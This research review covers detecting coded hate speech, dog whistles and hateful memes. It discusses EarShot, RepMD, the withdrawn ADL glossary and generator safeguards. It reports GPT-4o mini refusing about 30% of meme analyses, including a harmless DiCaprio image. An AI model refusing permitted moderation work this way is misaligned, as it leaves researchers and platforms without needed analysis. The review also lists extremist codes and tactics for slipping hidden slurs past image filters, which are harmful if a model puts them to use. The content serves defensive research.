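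Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether developers should remove such documents or keep them with an explanation of what they are. Keeping them with an explanation might preserve knowledge of the codes without presenting the ideology as normal, but it would take a lot of work, and the explanations would have to be correct.

De Kock and colleagues suggest using one model to generate text and another to monitor extremist content. The monitor could learn from Stormfront posts without any risk that a chatbot would repeat them. An encoder is particularly suitable because it does not write replies. It could still do harm if someone used it to profile people unfairly, so the team shares its models and data only with verified researchers who agree to conditions.

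A separate monitor would not help the chatbot itself refuse coded requests that it does not understand. The monitor would also need regular updates. The posts that De Kock and colleagues studied end in November 2024, so an encoder trained on them would have had no examples of a word that Incels members coined in 2026. A company could periodically retrain the encoder on newer posts and, between updates, put current examples in a general model's prompt. The results for Llama 3.3 suggest that such examples would be enough for most incel terms, but that Stormfront's acronyms would often need written definitions as well.

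## Lists of known codes: the search for unlisted terms and the withdrawn ADL glossary

Someone has to write those definitions and keep them current. Organisations such as the ADL publish lists of codes for this purpose. Researchers use the same lists as seed lists, either to collect posts containing the listed terms or as a starting point to look for new ones.

### What a list does for a safeguard

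Coded posts are so rare in an ordinary feed that labelling random posts would be a slow way to find them, so researchers usually search for known codes and label the results. Magu and colleagues did this with six code words in 2016, and ISD did it with about 1,000 keywords. A classifier trained on those posts learns little about codes missing from the list, and its test score won't show this if the test posts came from the same search.

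Some studies_classify messages using a list alone. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated social network, and counted a message as hate speech if it contained any term from the Weaponized Word, a human-compiled dictionary of hateful terms. To check this method, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the hatefulness of 500 messages with a listed term and 500 without. The average ratings were 2.39 and 1.48, a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations. The list may be good enough for studying trends, but the two groups' ratings overlap too much for it to be a reliable way to classify a single message. The check also couldn't reveal many of the codes missing from the list, because a few coded messages among the 500 without a listed term would hardly change the average, and GPT-4o might not have recognised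 them.

Moderators use lists to look up unfamiliar terms. A moderator who sees "DOTR", for example, can learn that it stands for "Day of the Rope", a reference to a 1978 neo-Nazi novel.

In The Conversation's *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation*, researchers at American University describe expanding a list of 46 antisemitic terms from a glossary by the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy organisation. Trained researchers read posts containing those terms and added 24 more. The team then built a program that picks out words that are frequent in a post but rare on the platform, and compares the words around them with the words around known antisemitic terms. The article gives no figures for the program's accuracy.

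This approach assumes that new codes appear alongside old ones. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* justifies this by reasoning that people who already write in code will invent another term when the existing ones can't express a new idea. That is plausible on a forum full of codes, but this method, like Magu and Luo's, could miss a code that spread without other codes around it.

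### From a glossary to a test

In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues published a glossary of about 340 English dog whistles, compiled by hand from academic work and community wikis. Each entry has a main form and its variants. The team also asked a language model for the hidden meanings. De Kock and colleagues report that the model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is. In another test, Mendelsohn and colleagues asked the model to name dog whistles itself and compared its answers with the glossary.

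A glossary shows which expressions can be codes, but not whether a particular post uses the hidden meaning. Kruk and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 by having GPT-4 pick out posts in which a term was a dog whistle. Their dataset, Silent Signals, includes 16,000 Reddit posts from 45 communities on controversial subjects. Because GPT-4 chose the posts, the dataset probably contains few coded uses that GPT-4 failed to recognize.

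Sasse and colleagues used both resources to build FETCH!, a test of whether a system can find codes that nobody has given it. They first check which listed codes occur in a large collection of posts. They give the system a random 20% of those codes, with all their variants, and hide the other 80%. The system then searches the collection and returns a list of candidates. A hidden code counts as found if a candidate exactly matches its main form or one of its variants. Recall is the share of hidden codes that the system finds, and precision is the share of its candidates that are hidden codes.

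The test uses three collections of posts. The Silent Signals posts from Reddit are the easiest, because every post contains a dog whistle. The second collection has about 300,000 posts from Gab, a network popular with the alt-right. The third, which Sasse and colleagues call realistic, has 7 million tweets from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 1 million contain a listed code.

Even the Twitter collection is only roughly realistic, because Sasse and colleagues found the 1 million tweets by matching the listed terms, without checking what the writers meant. The list includes "working class", "public school" and "cut taxes", so a tweet about a public school closing for snow could count as containing a dog whistle.

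### EarShot's two pipelines

Sasse and colleagues also built a system called EarShot to attempt the task. It gives every post an embedding and then, for each post that contains a known code, finds the other post with the closest embedding. For example, a post about "mass migration" might lead to one about "illegal aliens". EarShot can then process these neighbouring posts in two ways.

The DIRECT pipeline prompts a language model with a definition of a dog whistle and has it list any in each neighbouring post. The PREDICT pipeline uses less computation and first discards posts that look harmless, using either a hate-speech classifier or a yes-or-no question to a language model. A keyword extractor, a program that picks out the most important words in a text, then selects candidate terms from the remaining posts.

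To compare systems, Sasse and colleagues used F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight, because every false candidate costs a human reviewer time:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The table shows the version of each pipeline with the best F0.5 on each collection. The scores are percentages.

| Collection | Pipeline | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
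| Reddit | DIRECT | 20.31 | 56.30 | 23.29 |
| Reddit | PREDICT | 14.86 | 13.45 | 14.55 |
| Gab | DIRECT | 2.97 | 13.58 | 3.52 |
| Gab | PREDICT | 14.81 | 1.65 | 5.70 |
| Twitter | DIRECT | 0.94 | 60.29 | 1.17 |
| Twitter | PREDICT | 10.00 | 1.47 | 4.63 |

Older methods based on word embeddings or on predicting a missing word scored below 6% on all three collections. EarShot did clearly better, but its Twitter results were still far from good enough for a working detection system.

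The recall figures for Twitter are consistent with a list of 136 hidden codes. If the list was that long, PREDICT returned about 20 candidates, two of which were correct. Its precision was therefore 10%, and one more correct answer would have raised it to 15%. The best older method also found two codes but returned more false candidates.

DIRECT found about 82 of the 136. But a precision of 0.94% means that a reviewer would read about 106 candidates for every true code (1 / 0.0094), or roughly 8,700 in all. At one minute each, that would take about 145 hours, which is short enough that a large platform might prefer this pipeline to PREDICT despite its much lower F0.5 score. But one minute is seldom enough to judge a phrase like "Federal Reserve", which almost everyone uses innocently. At ten minutes each, a single search would keep one person busy for about nine months.

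DIRECT's results also depended heavily on the language model. With Llama 2 13B, it had its best F0.5 on Reddit and Gab but found nothing on Twitter. The 60% recall on Twitter came from Llama 3.1 8B, and Mistral 7B reached 46%.

### What EarShot missed

None of the systems found the emoji codes, such as the "OK" hand and the glass of milk, which white supremacists have adopted. Sasse and colleagues blame this on how models break text into pieces, which works badly for emoji. They also report that the systems missed phrases with many ordinary uses, including "Federal Reserve" and "Willie Horton".

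Recent codes were harder to find than old ones. The systems missed "jogger", which racists began using for Black people after white men killed Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, while he was out running in 2020. On Twitter, the best-scoring version of EarShot found only fairly explicit terms such as "illegal aliens". It found a few newer codes on Reddit, where every post contained one.

The filter in PREDICT is part of the problem. A classifier trained on open hatred is likely to discard posts whose wording looks innocent, including those with effective dog whistles. On Gab, EarShot mostly returned open slurs, while the simpler word-embedding method found several subtler terms. Sasse and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

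The language models dated from 2023 and 2024 and were small even for that time, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Sasse and colleagues chose them because other researchers can run them easily. A current model would probably reject many of DIRECT's false candidates, since it could better judge how a post uses a phrase. But it couldn't find codes in posts that the embedding search had missed, so that first stage would also need improving.

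Related tests of newer models don't measure the same ability. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, for example, gave models such as GPT-5-mini a definition of coded language, some examples and a single review, and asked whether the review contained coded language. A model could do well on that test without being able to search millions of posts for an unlisted term.

Searching a group's own forum may save more reading than a better model would. De Kock and colleagues searched the Incels and Stormfront forums without a seed list, and their expert accepted 46% of the candidate terms from Incels and 13% from Stormfront. These figures are not directly comparable with EarShot's, since in-group terms are common on such forums and many are harmless. But reading about eight candidates for each accepted Stormfront term is far more manageable than reading EarShot's 106.

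### Why a list can't score new codes

FETCH! hides codes from the system, but people had already discovered and published all of them. Sasse and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's training data may include these codes, or even the glossary itself. Finding a code may therefore be closer to recall than to discovery. FETCH! also chooses the hidden codes at random, so the system may receive a code from 2020 as a seed and get credit for finding one from the 1990s.

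The scoring would also count a real discovery as a false alarm, because a code that no researcher had noticed would not be on the hidden list. EarShot's actual precision could therefore be higher than the figure in the table.

To see whether this happened, Sasse and colleagues read the output of their best systems and picked out terms missing from the glossary. On Gab they found "Wakanda", the fictional African country in Marvel's *Black Panther*, which some users turned into an insult for Black people. This find is convincing, but two others, "brainwashing" and "oligarchy", are less so. In one of the posts they quote, "brainwashing" appears beside an open slur for Jews, and the slur alone makes the post antisemitic. On Twitter, the best-scoring system found no new codes.

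A better test would use only codes known before a certain date as seeds, hide the codes that appeared later, and use a model whose training data ended before those later codes appeared. This would measure discovery much more directly, but the researchers would have to wait for people to notice the later codes. The answer key would still omit any code that nobody had noticed.

Human reviewers can estimate precision without a list by judging each candidate. Recall is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many codes exist, but a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake could help. Suppose two teams search the same posts independently and find 40 and 30 codes, with 20 in common (all figures are invented). The second team found half of the first team's codes, so its 30 codes are probably about half of all the codes. That suggests a total of 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about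 10 remain unfound. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to miss the same codes, which is likely if neither can process emoji.

The list that FETCH! uses includes "America First", "big government" and "colorblind", although most people who say these things are expressing ordinary political views. Including such phrases in a research dataset mainly affects the scores, but in a public reference work, people who use them innocently may see the listing as an accusation.

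### The withdrawal of the ADL's glossary

The ADL launched its *Glossary of Extremism and Hate* in 2022 with about 900 entries and promised to update it regularly, according to Israel National News. By September 2025 it had over 1,000. The glossary was separate from the hate-symbol database that explains 88 and the triple parentheses. It had entries on code words such as "truecel", an incel term for a man who has never had a relationship, but also on groups, movements and individual killers. In the entry on "Trollface", a popular meme that some white supremacists have adopted, the ADL warned readers not to assume what a user meant by it.

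On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, the co-founder of Turning Point USA, a conservative student organisation. Later that month, social media users found that the ADL's glossary had an entry on Turning Point. Elon Musk, Donald Trump Jr. and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, condemned the ADL for it. On 30 September the ADL took down the whole glossary. Jewish Insider's *ADL deletes Glossary of Extremism under pressure from conservatives* was the first to report the removal.

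Critics mainly objected that the ADL had put a mainstream conservative group in a catalogue of extremists. Luna accused the ADL of labelling people a hate group for disagreeing with it. Musk wrote that such false labels encourage murder, according to The Independent's *ADL deletes ‘glossary of extremism’ after Elon Musk-led backlash*. His charge carried more weight because Kirk had died three weeks earlier.

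The ADL replied that it did not consider Turning Point an extremist group, and that a listing did not mean a group's purpose was to promote extremism or hate. The ADL had included the organisation because white nationalists openly attended its events and some people connected with it had made bigoted statements. The entry also recorded that Turning Point rejected white supremacist ideology.

The text of the entry was more balanced than the critics suggested. But the ADL wrote in the glossary's introduction that it judged that the views of those listed "can be considered extreme". That is hard to reconcile with its reply, and readers could reasonably take inclusion in a glossary of extremism as a judgement that the subject is extremist. The risk is greater when software uses a list, because a program that matches names may not process the qualifications in the entry.

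Another objection was mistaken. Musk posted a picture of the "Christian Identity" entry and wrote that the ADL "hates Christians". JTA's *ADL deletes ‘Glossary of Extremism and Hate’ amid flurry of right-wing criticism* explains that Christian Identity is a small extremist movement, not another name for Christianity. The ADL had described it as a white supremacist reading of the Bible in which Jews descend from the serpent in Eden. Like a dog whistle, the name confused readers because it looks harmless to outsiders.

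Critics also objected to the selection. Pritchett (2025), in *Anti-Defamation League retires glossary of extremist groups after backlash*, notes that the glossary included the "America First" movement but left out Antifa and Black Lives Matter. It also listed groups that are not conservative, such as the Nation of Islam. Betar US, a far-right Jewish group that the ADL had added in February, welcomed the deletion. Without published inclusion criteria, outsiders could not easily tell whether an omission reflected bias, a lack of evidence or a judgement that the group was not extremist.

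In its statement, the ADL gave different reasons for the withdrawal. It said that a growing number of entries were outdated, that people had intentionally misrepresented and misused others, and that its experts had developed more comprehensive resources. It did not identify the outdated entries.

The claim about outdated entries is believable, since a reference work with over 1,000 entries on a changing vocabulary needs constant revision. But that would be a reason to correct or remove only the outdated entries, and the ADL removed the entire glossary within days of the attacks. Political pressure very probably determined the timing, even if the ADL had wanted to replace the glossary anyway. The pressure continued the day after the deletion, when FBI director Kash Patel announced that the bureau would cut ties with the ADL, which he accused of spying on Americans, according to Al Jazeera's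 *Why is ADL, the Jewish advocacy group, receiving blowback from MAGA?* (2025).

The ADL kept a longer background article on Turning Point online. It had softened some of the wording the day before the withdrawal and added a section on Kirk's support for Israel, but the article still described links to extremists.

### After the glossary

JTA reports that researchers and journalists had often cited the glossary. None of the coverage mentions an AI company that depended on it, so the effect on safeguards is unknown. Anyone who had saved a copy could still use its definitions but would get no more updates. A company that relied on the glossary alone would have suddenly lost its source, for reasons unrelated to how well the glossary explained code words.

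Most of the reported objections concerned groups and movements. In May 2026, the ADL's website still listed its hate-symbol database, which explains symbols and has no entries judging a student organisation. A company that wants a dependable list could therefore keep code words separate from judgements about organisations. This would not prevent every dispute, since "America First" is both a slogan and a movement.

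The ADL did not announce a direct replacement for the glossary. In September 2026 it launched an online hub about communities that draw young people into violence, including networks that blackmail children and forums that glorify mass killers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL launches hub examining online communities influencing youth into violence*, the hub has a field guide to these communities' slang and symbols, a map of attacks and advice on assessing threats. The guide covers part of what the glossary did, but a moderator looking up a term from an ordinary white supremacist forum may need another source.

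Decoding Hate, a research programme at New York University, is more ambitious. An essay by its leader, also titled *Decoding Hate*, describes a glossary that the team was still finalising in mid-2026. The programme covers antisemitism, anti-Black racism, anti-Asian racism and misogyny. It builds on an earlier project in which experts labelled more than 300,000 online comments and described 40 antisemitic concepts.

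The new glossary will explain the ideas behind codes as well as their wording. According to the essay, lists of words go out of date quickly because vocabulary changes within months, while the ideas behind it last for decades. Its example is "Dan is not suicidal", a comment that people repeatedly leave under posts by the influencer Dan Bilzerian, who blames world events on hidden Jewish power. The comment implies that if Bilzerian dies, the same hidden power will have murdered him and disguised the murder as suicide. A list of slurs would contain none of these words. An entry on the underlying conspiracy theory might help a moderator understand both this comment and later versions that name someone else.

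To find such phrases, the team reads complete discussions around selected events, such as a march or an influencer's trip, instead of searching for keywords. This avoids the main weakness of a seed list but covers much less material. In one study, the team labelled 1,379 pieces of text from six discussions, whereas FETCH! included 7 million tweets. To cover more, the team plans to train models on the experts' labels and to use a model only where it matches the experts well enough on unseen material. The team could still miss a code that circulates away from the chosen events.

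The programme has some protection against the kind of dispute that ended the ADL's glossary. It classifies what a statement means in context and keeps no records on individuals. The team intends to publish its rules, marks concepts on which trained readers often disagree, and does not count a statement as hateful if its meaning is still ambiguous. These are good safeguards, but they won't settle every political argument. For example, the programme's list of racist concepts includes some appeals to colourblindness, which many conservatives regard as a sincere principle of equal treatment.

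This kind of documentation can influence a platform's rules. Members of the earlier project collected evidence that people use "Zionist" as a stand-in for "Jew", as in claims that Zionists control the banks, and discussed it with Meta's policy team. In July 2024 Meta added such uses to the strictest level of its hate-speech policy. The essay does not show how much the evidence contributed to that decision. Still, discussing evidence with a platform's policy team is a more direct route from research to a safeguard than publishing a glossary that moderators have to consult themselves.

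The team also plans an online dashboard, updated at least weekly, that will track hateful concepts and the codes that express them. The public will see only broad trends, because a live guide to current codes could also teach people to use them. Verified institutions will be able to search the details. The restriction is sensible, although a small platform may have to wait for approval before it can look up a code its users already know.

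## Hateful memes that change over time

A glossary of code words misses many hateful memes, because a meme can be hateful even if no single part of it would be on a list. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives a mild example. The words "love the way you smell today" are harmless, and so is a photograph of a skunk, but together they make an insult. A program that checks the words and the picture separately will miss the insult.

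Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a test around this problem. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for "benign confounders", minimal changes to the picture or the words that make the meme harmless. Putting the same words over a picture of roses gives one confounder, and putting "skunks have a very particular smell" over the skunk gives another. The insult shares its words with one harmless meme and its picture with the other, so a program has to combine words and picture to classify all three correctly.

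The dataset has 10,000 memes. Half of those in the test set are hateful, and in four-fifths of these the hatred depends on the combination of words and picture. In 2020, a model that used only the words classified 62.8% of the test memes correctly, and one that used only the pictures classified about 53% correctly, little better than guessing. The best model that used both reached 69.5%, while trained annotators reached 84.7%. Models have since nearly matched the annotators. In September 2026, *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 83.5% on this dataset with a small open model trained for the task.

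The test is better at measuring whether a model understands an image and its text together than whether it recognizes coded images. To avoid copyright problems, the annotators rebuilt every meme with a stock photograph and dropped a meme if no photograph preserved its meaning. That probably removed many memes that depend on a particular picture, such as a cartoon frog or the face of a convicted terrorist.

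People also change memes as they reuse them, by inserting a new target into a familiar template or combining parts of several older memes. *Evolver* (2024) uses the resemblance between new and old memes to detect hateful ones, although it notes that existing technology can't reliably work out which came first. Templates can also mislead detectors. In *FBHM* (2026), a benchmark that puts different groups into fixed templates, false alarms clustered around particular templates.

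One way to keep up is to compare each new meme with a store of labelled examples. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that developers can update by adding examples, without retraining it. This shortens the deployment delay, but the detector works best when the new meme resembles a stored one.

### RepMD: detecting a meme by its design

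Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *All Changes May Have Invariant Principles*, try to detect new memes that look nothing like the old ones. Their system, RepMD, is based on the assumption that people who make harmful memes keep using the same design steps. One example attaches a general complaint about parenting to "crazy women", and another circles the nose studs in a picture of Black people. The targets and pictures differ, but both memes apply a general observation to one group, a design Jiang and colleagues call "human specification".

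RepMD starts with old memes that people have labelled. Five multimodal models, including GPT-4o, classify each one, and RepMD keeps the memes that at least three of them get wrong. A larger model, Qwen3-VL, then writes a sentence explaining each wrong answer. It also sorts the memes by subject, such as gender, religion or politics, and adds the most common mistakes to the detector's instructions.

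Qwen3-VL next works backwards from each failure to the steps that the meme's maker probably took. It analyses what could have replaced each element of the meme, why the maker chose that element and whether the replacement would be harmful. RepMD stores the results as a graph modelled on the "attack trees" that security engineers use to map how someone could break into a system. The graph links each method to the goal it serves, and uses "and", "or" and "not" to show how methods combine.

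Many memes produce nearly identical steps, so RepMD prunes the graph. It compares the wording of each node, i, with that of another node, j:

score(i, j) = max(0, similarity of i to its root − similarity of i to j)

The root is the goal or broad subject that the node belongs to. A step scores well if it is close to its goal and unlike the other steps. RepMD then applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, and drops the nodes that contribute least.

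To classify a new meme, the detection model first retrieves the steps that seem relevant and rewrites them as guidance for that meme.

### Results on new types and later months

The main test used 56,192 memes from an existing collection, divided into racism, misogyny, offensiveness, sarcasm and toxicity. With RepMD's guidance, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro reached the headline accuracy of 81.1%, and GPT-4o reached 82.3%. Without RepMD, both models scored about 70%.

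Jiang and colleagues also built the graph from four types of meme and tested it on the fifth. They compared RepMD with three other detectors: Mod-Hate, MIND and RA-HMD.

| Detector | Accuracy, same type | Accuracy, unseen type |
|---|---|---|
| Mod-Hate | 63.3% | 44.7% |
| MIND | 66.4% | 46.9% |
| RA-HMD | 72.2% | 51.8% |
| Doubao with RepMD | 81.1% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o with RepMD | 82.3% | 80.0% |

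Across the four models that used RepMD, accuracy fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points on unseen types, compared with 19.5 points for the other detectors. This comparison probably overstates RepMD's advantage, because two of the other detectors did worse than chance on unseen types. GPT-4o on its own, with no stored memes of any type, scored 69.4%. A test that removed the graph gives better evidence of its value, as GPT-4o's accuracy on unseen types fell from 80.0% to 70.9%.

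To test detection over time, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 Twitter memes from 2025, 500 from each quarter. Three experienced researchers labelled them. The team used 400 memes from each quarter to build the graph and 100 for testing. The table compares detectors that learned from memes from the same quarter as the test memes with detectors that learned from the previous quarter's.

| Detector | April–June | July–September | October–December |
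|---|---|---|---|
| RA-HMD, same quarter | 44.9% | 51.5% | 55.2% |
| RA-HMD, previous quarter | 31.2% | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o alone | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| GPT-4o with RepMD, same quarter | 60% | 66% | 80% |
| GPT-4o with RepMD, previous quarter | 65% | 65% | 78% |
| Doubao alone | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Doubao with RepMD, same quarter | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Doubao with RepMD, previous quarter | 80% | 80% | 85% |

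On average, RepMD did 0.3 points better with the older graph, while RA-HMD lost about 12 points with older memes. RA-HMD is again a weak baseline, since it scored 31.2% on a yes-or-no question and reversing every answer would have given 68.8%. Comparing RepMD with the same models without it is more informative, and with the older graph it improved their scores by about 15 points on average.

### Do the principles stay constant?

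These results are decent evidence that a graph stays useful for a few months, but much weaker evidence that the principles behind memes never change. Each graph was only one quarter older than the memes it was tested on, although the data would have allowed a harder test of a January–March graph on October–December memes. With 100 test memes, a score of 80% also has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the test could miss a moderate decline.

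The memes may not have drifted much during 2025. GPT-4o's training data ends well before then, so memes about that year's events were new to it. If the memes had become steadily less familiar, its accuracy without RepMD should have fallen, but it rose from 50% to 65%.

People posted the memes in RepMD's test before Jiang and colleagues published the system in January 2026, so nobody made them to evade it. The test therefore covers ordinary change, not adversarial drift. Jiang and colleagues attribute only 5% of RepMD's errors to memes with a completely unseen design. They attribute 60% to very simple features, such as Minecraft cubes that stand for people, and 35% to models that ignored the guidance and guessed. The 5% is encouraging, but it would probably grow if meme makers had a reason to avoid designs that the graph covered.

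Researchers can partly imitate such a reaction. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the later test sets of Facebook's challenge included harmless memes chosen because a model called VisualBERT misjudged them. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) describes a detector that, like RepMD, retrieves lessons from past mistakes. Its accuracy dropped only slightly on adversarial memes and stayed 7.8 points above that of the same model without the lessons. This is encouraging, but a real meme maker can see which posts stay up and keep trying.

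Jiang and colleagues' explanation for the stable results is also narrower than their claim. They note that groups such as Minecraft players and K-pop fans copy the style of their opinion leaders. Such a style may well last a year, but a new leader could change it. As an example of such a style, some violent memes replace a real weapon with Minecraft's exploding "creeper". GPT-4o correctly judged 31 of 50 memes with this kind of substitution on its own and 47 with RepMD. Here the graph seems to work much like a glossary, giving the model the meaning of a known substitute.

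Other teams have chosen different features to treat as constant. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) proposes that hateful memes rely on presupposed context and false claims. In *Shedding the Facades, Connecting the Domains*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue that hateful videos change form but keep attacking people for characteristics such as race and gender. Their system adapts a trained detector to unlabelled videos by grouping similar videos and pulling each one's representation towards the centre of its group. This is supposed to capture the constant "core" of the hatred.

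Li and colleagues tested this by moving detectors between video collections from BitChute, YouTube and Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The test was therefore across platforms and languages instead of time. Average accuracy rose from 61.5% to 65.5%, but most of the videos were harmless, so labelling every video "not hateful" would have scored 64.7%. The system did learn something, since its macro-F1 of 0.61 is well above what that labelling would get. However, only about half the videos in the groups that Li and colleagues examined were hateful, so it is hard to see how the centre of such a group could represent hatred.

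A more general principle is likely to last longer, but it is less useful for separating hatred from ordinary jokes. Many harmless memes attribute a habit to a group, and harmful memes are rare in an ordinary feed, so most of the memes RepMD flagged there would probably be harmless.

A platform could rebuild RepMD's graph every quarter from a few hundred new memes, so it would not have to assume that the principles stay constant. People would still have to notice and label those memes first.

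### Refusals that block the analysis

A detector built on a general model can also fail because the model refuses to discuss the meme. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 500 items from the Hateful Memes dataset and asked it to analyse the image, then the text, then both together, and to classify the meme. The model refused to give a verdict on 144 (about 30%) of the 487 memes with usable results.

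To find the cause, Selvanayagam and Kurti resent the image from each refused meme with a neutral request to analyse it. The model refused 72 of the 144 images. They concluded that separate image and text filters had each caused half of the original refusals, before the model could process the image and text together. Some refusals were clearly mistaken. For example, the model would not analyse a popular meme picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing, even without the accompanying text.

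The experiment can't establish what caused the refusals. Selvanayagam and Kurti never sent the text alone. If the model accepted an image but refused the whole meme, it may have been reacting to the combination of image and text, which they say the filters ignore. The memes in this dataset also have their words printed on the picture, so sending only the image did not remove the text. The second request also no longer asked about hatred. A standard apology could come from the model's own refusal training instead of a separate filter.

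For a platform, the lack of a verdict matters more than why the model refused. A platform that treats refusals as a sign of hatred will remove harmless jokes, while one that treats them as approval may let through the worst memes. Sending 30% of memes to human reviewers would be expensive. Refusals also affect research. Xu and colleagues left closed models such as OpenAI's out of their 2026 comparison because safety filtering might block responses to highly harmful memes.

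### Memes from other cultures

The refusal rate seems to depend heavily on how researchers prompt the model. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, also tested GPT-4o mini, partly on memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. Fewer than 0.5% of the outputs in their study lacked a valid label, and any refusals would have counted among them.

They mainly wanted to know how well models judge memes from outside the English-speaking world. They used six existing collections of Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish memes, ranging from 179 German memes to 6,852 Bengali ones. They wrote the instructions in English or in the memes' language, and included either no examples or one for each label, chosen by native speakers. The table shows macro-F1 averaged over the six languages.

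| Model | No examples, English instructions | No examples, native instructions | With examples, English instructions | With examples, native instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese version) | 0.482 | 0.287 | 0.435 | 0.528 |
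| InstructBLIP | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.593 |

Adding examples to native-language instructions helped every model. Wang and colleagues also recommend native-language instructions, but without examples, these instructions lowered the average score for four of the six models. GPT-4o mini's score on Arabic memes fell from 0.655 to 0.316. Wang and colleagues found the model overreacted to individual sensitive words in the native language, even in harmless or sarcastic memes.

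With English instructions and no examples, Gemini scored higher on the Arabic memes (0.756) than on the English ones (0.650). The English dataset was designed to be hard, so these scores can't establish whether models understand one culture's memes better than another's.

Wang and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of translating a meme's caption into English before judging it. This lowered scores for all the models. In one Arabic meme, a man complains during a quarrel that his partner has put him off women. The Arabic is an ordinary exaggeration, but Google Translate produced "You made me hate girls", and the model labelled the meme hateful.

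Some of the drop may have come from mixing two languages in one meme rather than from lost meaning. The researchers translated only the separate caption and left any words in the picture in the original language, and native speakers gave the German-to-English captions full marks for preserving meaning. Translation would probably do more harm to a code based on a pun or dialect, since a literal version could remove the code.

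### Memes that require background knowledge

Models can also describe everything in a meme correctly but miss its meaning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models on 250 hateful and 250 harmless memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, with and without three worked examples. The share of hateful memes they identified ranged from 32% for a small Qwen model to 57% for GPT-4o mini, both with examples.

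One meme put the words "family trip in Mexico" over a picture of a distressed migrant family. The Qwen model recognised a border agent and probable immigrants but found nothing offensive. Claude 3 Haiku described it as a family holiday. Chowdhury and colleagues classify this as a failure to detect "coded or nuanced hate", but the meme contains no insider code, and anyone who follows the news could understand it. A meme that did use insider code would probably be harder for these models to detect.

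Some correct answers were based on faulty reasoning. GPT-4o mini flagged a racist meme about Black children, but it cited a harmless part of the wording and missed the racist part. This answer would still count as correct in an accuracy score, but a model that is right by luck may fail when the wording changes. LLaVA, an open model, and Claude 3 Haiku wrongly flagged a neutral meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish".

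Training can improve how models reason about hateful memes. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) first taught a model the detailed categories in a moderation manual, then rewarded explanations that led it to a confident, correct verdict. This discourages muddled explanations, but it can still reward a false one that leads to the right verdict.

Xu and colleagues added the missing knowledge to the training data. For each training meme, a program searched Wikipedia for the people, events or symbols involved and wrote an explanation of what the words, the picture and the two together meant. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on these explanations, then trained it to label memes. The model scored 63.4% without training, 75.6% after training on labels alone and 81.9% after training on both explanations and labels. A final round of training on the memes it labeled with the least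 confidence raised the score to 83.5%.

These gains suggest that missing background information explains much of the older models' weakness, as de Kock and colleagues found with incel vocabulary. But the training memes date from 2020 or earlier, so the model would still lack the background needed to understand a meme about last week's news.

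## Coded requests to text, image and video generators

Moderators judge memes that already exist, but a company that runs a generator (an AI system that produces text, images or video on request) also has to judge the request before anything is produced. A check on the finished picture can catch a hateful result from a harmless-looking prompt, but it may miss things that were obvious in the prompt. For example, if a user asks for a picture of a named mass murderer dancing, the result may just show a man dancing.

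*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case of harmless prompts producing hateful images. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make 1,860 optical illusions, pictures of ordinary scenes that contain a hidden slur or hate symbol. Human annotators saw the hidden message in 1,571 of them (84.5%). The text prompts described only the scenery, so checking them would not have caught the hidden messages. Stable Diffusion's built-in check on the finished pictures blocked 3.0%.

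Other detectors did little better. The best of six moderation classifiers caught about a quarter of the hidden symbols, and the best of nine multimodal models caught about a tenth. Hiding the symbols only partly explains these misses, because five of the six classifiers also missed more than half of the symbols when Qu and colleagues tested them on unhidden symbols. Blurring the pictures and then increasing the contrast made the hidden messages much easier to detect, so a company could add those steps to its output check.

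Neither check covers what users do with a picture afterwards. Violence Prevention Network's *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026) describes a German far-right Instagram account with 24,000 followers that posts apparently AI-generated pictures of proud, blond white people, including mothers with children. The account adds slogans and repeatedly promotes "remigration". A request for a picture of a blonde mother is harmless, and refusing it would be absurd. The political meaning comes from the text and the account, which the platform can examine but the generator cannot.

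### What extremists have made

Researchers documented a wide range of AI-generated extremist material in 2025 and 2026. According to VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), jihadist supporters favour symbols such as lions and armed horsemen, and have also hidden the faces of popular leaders in landscapes. They largely avoid gore, which could trigger safeguards. They also avoid showing faces, which can look like evasion but has a religious reason. Extreme-right users put well-known terrorists in cute or banal scenes and add the number of people those terrorists killed.

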